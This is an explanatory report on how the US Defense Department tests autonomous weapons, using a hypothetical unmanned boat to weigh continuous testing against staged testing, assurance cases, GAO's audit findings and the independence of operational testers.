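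The House Armed Services Committee published a section for the fiscal 2027 defense bill that would create a central register of test facilities, including university and commercial ones, and authorize regional test hubs. These changes could shorten the wait for a range, which matters to a program that needs 230 live trials, but they would not give the Director more staff or restore the reports. The House passed its version in July, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In mid-November, Legal 500 reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version.

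## Continuous testing as a replacement for stages

More test ranges would shorten one kind of delay, but running the stages in sequence causes another. On the classic pathway, the contractor tests first, then the government's developmental testers, then the operational testers, and each group may wait for the one before it. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share their findings until they had signed the report and given it to the program. If the report on the example boat's May trials took until September, engineers could spend the summer building on a fault that testers already knew about.

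Supporters of continuous testing want these groups to work at the same time, share results as they arrive and keep testing after the system enters service. This approach is attractive for an autonomous system that changes every few months, but it is less clear what would happen to the independent test at the end.

### From integrated testing to a continuum

Department policy already encourages shared test events through integrated testing, but programs do not always get the full benefit. The usual reasons, according to the Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), are government test teams unprepared for the work or poorly integrated into it, and unexpected changes in the schedules of ranges and military users. Congress requested the study from the board, which gives the department independent advice.

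The board also described how a system can meet every requirement and still do badly in operational testing. A program sets its requirements early, and operational testers may not judge the system until years later, against threats that have advanced since. Better scheduling would not solve this problem.

The proposed continuum goes further than integrated testing, because it starts before there is a formal program and has no fixed end. The board had recommended continuous, iterative development for software in 2018. In March 2023 the department's developmental testing office published *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum*, and in August 2024 the board applied the idea to weapons generally. It wanted acquisition programs to use results from early research, far more testing to be automated, and data that systems collect in training and operations to be stored centrally. The department's 2025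 guidebook for autonomous systems then listed the continuum as one of two overarching challenges in testing them.

GAO found in December 2025 that the Defense Department had not written the continuum into policy or adopted it in practice, although officials had drafted a policy revision that would include it.

The need for continuous testing also varies. Software that recognizes tanks and other major combat equipment may seldom need updating, and the Defense Science Board considered existing test processes generally adequate for it. Systems that counter roadside bombs may need new techniques within days or hours, so most of their testing would have to be automated, with a human tester reviewing the results. An electronic warfare system that adapts during a fight leaves no time for human review, so the board wanted limits on its inputs and outputs, which testers would check before deployment.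 The example boat, with new software every 13 weeks, falls between the first two cases.

### One trial and its users

Suppose that during developmental testing the boat follows a fishing vessel for an hour on a dark night. The guidebook leaves out organizational roles, so the program has to decide for itself who does what. This is one workable arrangement:

1. **Planning.** The developmental testers want to know whether the boat stays at least 500 meters from the other vessel. The operational testers, who belong to the program's joint test team, ask for two changes. A sailor supervises from shore instead of an engineer, and the fishing crew choose their own course.

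2. **Recording.** The boat logs what its software detects and decides. A government radar tracks both vessels, so nobody has to rely on the contractor's log for the distance between them. The testers also note the software version, the sea state and any help the engineers give the sailor.

3. **Evaluation.** The fishing vessel stops to haul its nets, and the boat comes within 420 meters. The developmental testers record a failed requirement, and the contractor's engineers search the log for the cause. The operational testers are more interested in the sailor, who took 40 seconds to notice.

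4. **Decisions.** The program manager orders a repair that week. At Milestone C, the official deciding on low-rate production sees the fault and the results of the retest. The operational testers add net-hauling to their plan for the final test, and after fielding they can check patrol records for the same mistake.

If the operational testers had waited for their own stage of testing, they might have learned about the sailor's slow reaction months later, when the supervisor's screen would have been harder to change.

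Developmental and operational testers won't always want the same trial, though. Developmental testers looking for the cause of a problem need to repeat an encounter exactly, while operational testers want a fishing crew to behave as it normally would. The program will still need some trials that are useful mainly to one group or the other.

### The integrated decision support key

The Department of Defense includes an "Integrated Decision Support Key" in its plans for the continuum. This is the key in the test master plan that links decisions to data, and part of one for the boat might look like this:

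| Decision | Question | Data needed | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin low-rate production | Does the boat keep its distance at night? | Radar tracks from 45 night trials | Developmental testers |
| Begin full-rate production | Can typical sailors supervise eight boats? | Missed warnings and late interventions | Operational test agency |
| Release a retrained classifier | Has it become worse at recognizing ferries? | Old and new scores on the same unseen pictures | Independent testers |
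| Send boats to a new region | Does the traffic there resemble the traffic in the tests? | Shipping records and early patrol data | The fleet and the testers |

Planners can use the table to find decisions with no supporting data, which are gaps in the test plan, and expensive trials that support no decision, which may be unnecessary. The last two rows matter most for continuous testing because those decisions will come up repeatedly after the boat enters service.

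The key would be more useful if each row also included a result, written down before the trials, that would delay the decision. Otherwise officials could receive everything on the list and still approve a boat that had performed badly.

### An assurance case for keeping clear

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, secure or fit for its purpose. Its writers start with a broad claim and break it into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They also explain why the evidence supports the claim, and look for "defeaters," which are reasons the claim might be false. The Department of Defense recommends that programs develop the case alongside the system, so that each can improve the other.

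Suppose the Navy wants to rely on the claim that the boat, on night patrols in its home waters, stays at least 500 meters from other vessels in at least 99% of encounters. The boat's engineers argue that it will keep this distance if it detects each vessel in time, chooses a safe course and follows it.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The boat detects vessels in time | Live trials against vessels of several sizes | No trial used an unlit wooden boat, which is hard to see on camera or radar |
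| It chooses a safe course | 20,000 simulated encounters using the boat's real software | Simulated vessels never stop to haul nets |
| It follows that course | Turning and stopping trials at sea | The fuel tank was half empty, and a fully loaded boat turns more slowly |

The engineers can answer the third defeater with a day of trials on a full tank, and the second by adding net-hauling to the simulator and checking it against the night trial. The first is harder to answer, because if unlit wooden boats are common in the home waters, either the engineers have to improve the sensors or the Navy has to accept a weaker claim.

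Even if the evidence shows that each of the three smaller claims holds in 99% of encounters, the boat may keep clear in only about 97% of them, because a failure at any step can make the whole maneuver fail. To support 99% overall, the engineers could allow each step to fail in a third of 1% of encounters. Showing this with 90% confidence under the zero-failure rule takes 690 trials of each step, compared with 230 trials of the whole boat. Even then, each of the three results has up to a 10% chance of being misleading, so confidence in all three could be as low as 70%. Splitting up the claim therefore saves money only when trials of the parts are much cheaper than full encounters. The department acknowledges that overall confidence in an assurance case is difficult to assess.

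A missing claim is harder to spot than a weak one. Even if the boat detects a speedboat, chooses the best course and follows it perfectly, the speedboat could still chase it and come within 500 meters. None of the three rows covers this case, and more evidence for them would not reveal the omission. Someone with no stake in the boat should therefore try to find flaws in the argument before officials rely on it.

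The case becomes more useful once the boat changes. If engineers replace the camera, they can see from it that the detection evidence is out of date but the turning trials are still valid. But a full case takes time and specialist staff to maintain, which may be hard to justify for a cheap drone unless thousands of them share the same software.

### GAO's comparison with leading companies

From August 2023 to December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined how the department was modernizing its testing. GAO compared the department's written policies with practices it had earlier found at leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles and ask users for feedback throughout. They also use digital twins, which are virtual copies that update with data from the real product, and digital threads, which give everyone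 working on a product the same current data.

The auditors interviewed officials and visited one test organization in each military department. They reviewed binding policies and left out guidance, which programs may ignore, so a document like the autonomy guidebook could not have improved the result. They found the practices mostly in the pathways for software and urgent needs:

| Pathway | What the department's test policies called for |
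|---|---|
| Software | Testers help develop the acquisition strategy, and test plans use repeated cycles |
| Urgent | User feedback supports improvements to the design |
| Middle tier | Testers help develop the acquisition strategy, but plans need not use repeated cycles |
| Major capability | Only the operational test policy involves testers in the acquisition strategy, and plans need not use repeated cycles |

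Cybersecurity was an exception because all programs had to test it repeatedly. The gaps are largest in major programs, where the department spends most. It planned to invest about $2.3 trillion in 79 major programs and about $44.5 billion in 20 middle tier programs.

GAO also looked at eight programs:

- **Air Force:** the T-7A trainer, the F-22 and the F-35.
- **Army:** the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, the XM30 infantry vehicle and the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft.
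- **Navy:** the Ford-class aircraft carrier and the Ship to Shore Connector, an amphibious craft.

GAO found no evidence that any of the eight programs had put the practices into effect in testing. Officials from nearly half the programs said they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy. GAO acknowledges that eight programs can't represent the whole department. But the auditors had favored programs that seemed likely to use modern design tools or test methods, so the finding is more informative than it would be for eight programs chosen at random.

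GAO addressed four of its 13 recommendations to the Secretary of Defense and three to each service secretary, repeating a few requests across them. It wants policies that give testers a say in acquisition strategies, require repeated and integrated testing with digital twins and digital threads, and include agreements for continuing user feedback.

The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Army accepted all three addressed to it. The Air Force also accepted all three of its recommendations but said its existing policy already satisfied two of them, which GAO disputed. The Navy rejected the recommendation on user agreements because its policy already directs programs to work with fleet operators when they choose mission tasks and test conditions. GAO replied that this is not the same as a process for getting users' views throughout testing.

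The department also asked GAO to estimate what GAO's recommendations would cost and save. GAO agreed that costs matter but gave no estimate. Its review covered policies for weapons in general, and the closest to an unmanned system among the eight programs it reviewed was the XM30, formerly called the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle. The review did not measure whether continuous testing finds more faults or saves time, for autonomous systems or any others. The comparison with companies is also limited because a company's customers use its product every day and complain when it fails, while a weapon may spend years in peacetime service before it meets the conditions that matter most.

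### Independence when testers share events

The first objection to continuous testing is that people who plan a trial together may stop judging it independently. An operational tester who spent two years helping to improve the boat may find it hard to call it ineffective. The program also gains more chances to influence which results count. Suppose the boat fails four of 20 runs, a success rate of 80%. If the program persuades the testers to exclude two of the failures because the conditions were unrealistic, the rate rises to 89%.

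Integrated testing was already policy, and it does not replace the final test, the initial operational test, which GAO notes the law still requires.

The Defense Science Board strongly favored continuous testing but wanted to keep separate offices overseeing developmental and operational testing. It considered putting both kinds of testing under a new director, and moving the Director's work to the under secretary for research and engineering. It concluded that neither change was likely to speed up testing and that both would sacrifice independent operational testing. In its view, developmental testing is part of building a system, while operational testing is closer to grading it. The board was relying on cooperation between the offices as they were in 2024, before the cuts to the Director's staff.

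This reply is convincing for shared data but less so for shared judgment. In the guidebook, the Department of Defense wants to sort data by context and use, with less emphasis on who collected them. That is reasonable for a government radar track but would be risky for a contractor's summary of the same trial, because the contractor chose what to leave out. Testers can protect themselves by keeping the raw data and deciding before each run whether it will count, which would keep the two failures in the example in the total.

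Developmental trials may also be too easy to show much about how a system would perform on a winter patrol. Supporters can reply that shared planning is the best way to make early trials harder, as the operational testers did with the fishing vessel. Formal operational tests are not always realistic either. Kessel Run, an Air Force software program, told the board's task force that operational testers often judged it against requirements that no longer matched what users needed.

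Even so, it is safer to use developmental results to decide where to look for failures than to justify running fewer final trials. A wrong guess about where the boat might fail wastes a few trials, but giving too much weight to easy developmental runs could let a bad boat pass.

### Keeping a point at which someone can refuse

When testing is divided into stages, someone eventually has to decide whether to approve or reject a program. Continuous testing could allow that decision to be put off indefinitely, because there may always be another update on the way to fix whatever is wrong.

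Small changes make this worse. Suppose the boat gets new software every week, and each version lowers its success rate by 0.2 percentage points. Testers who compared each version with the one before would need more than 30,000 trials of each to detect the drop reliably. After 26 weeks the success rate would have fallen from 99% to 93.8%, although each version had seemed as good as the one before. Testers can catch the decline by comparing each version with the original standard.

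Supporters of continuous testing could point out that the stages do not guarantee a refusal either, since officials may go ahead after a bad report from the Director. The law guarantees only a pause and an independent opinion. A major program that tests continuously must still have both, so this objection is weaker than it looks for the first production decision.

The objection is stronger after fielding, when updates can arrive without any such pause. The Defense Science Board, like the guidebook, recommended separating safety-critical software from the rest. Developers could then change the map display on shore every week, but changes to the boat's collision-avoidance software would first need more intensive testing and certification.

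The Navy would still need a named official who can block a release, a limit that the official sets in advance, and a rule for missing evidence. The safest rule is to keep the old software on the boats until the evidence arrives. Otherwise, a delay in the test report would favor releasing the update.

In the guidebook, the department describes a conflict between the speed and the quality of testing, and says that independent testers must deliver results quickly without losing credibility. It does not say what they should do when they can't do both.

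### Evidence from programs that tried to move faster

Kessel Run, which develops software for the Air Force's Air Operations Center, is the best-documented American example of continuous testing in the board's study. Developmental and operational testers work inside the program, and automated tests run alongside them. According to a December 2021 briefing to the task force, the program delivered new software once a week on average. Across all its applications, it delivered software every 3.3 hours, and new code was typically in use about eight hours after the team committed to writing it.

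The program achieved this speed partly by accepting risk. It routinely released software before formal tests were complete, and users reported the bugs they found. That can work for software like Kessel Run's, which is not safety-critical, but an unmanned boat with a steering bug could hit a tanker before anyone had time to report the bug.

The Defense Science Board also does not report how many faults reached users or how a similar program that tested in stages performed. Kessel Run therefore shows that embedded testers can keep up with very fast releases, but not that they catch as many faults as testing in stages does.

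The board found that recent programs for hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, had tried to save time by replacing gradual tests of parts with flights of complete weapons. Most of those flights failed. This supports testing early and often, but also doing some tests in order, because it is expensive to discover a bad component by flying a complete weapon.

Continuous testing also requires physical test facilities. The board counted about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction projects for these facilities, a backlog that would take 65 years to clear at the recent rate of about $100 million a year. A program that runs simulations every night could still wait months to test in open water.

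A fair comparison of staged and continuous testing would not be hard to design. An official told GAO that the developmental testing office was looking for programs to be the first to try the continuum. In one of these programs, engineers could plant known faults in copies of the software and give two test teams the same budget. One team would test in stages and the other continuously, and the engineers would record how many faults each team found and when. They would need to plant more than 20 faults, because if one team found 16 of 20 and the other found 12, the difference could easily be due to chance.
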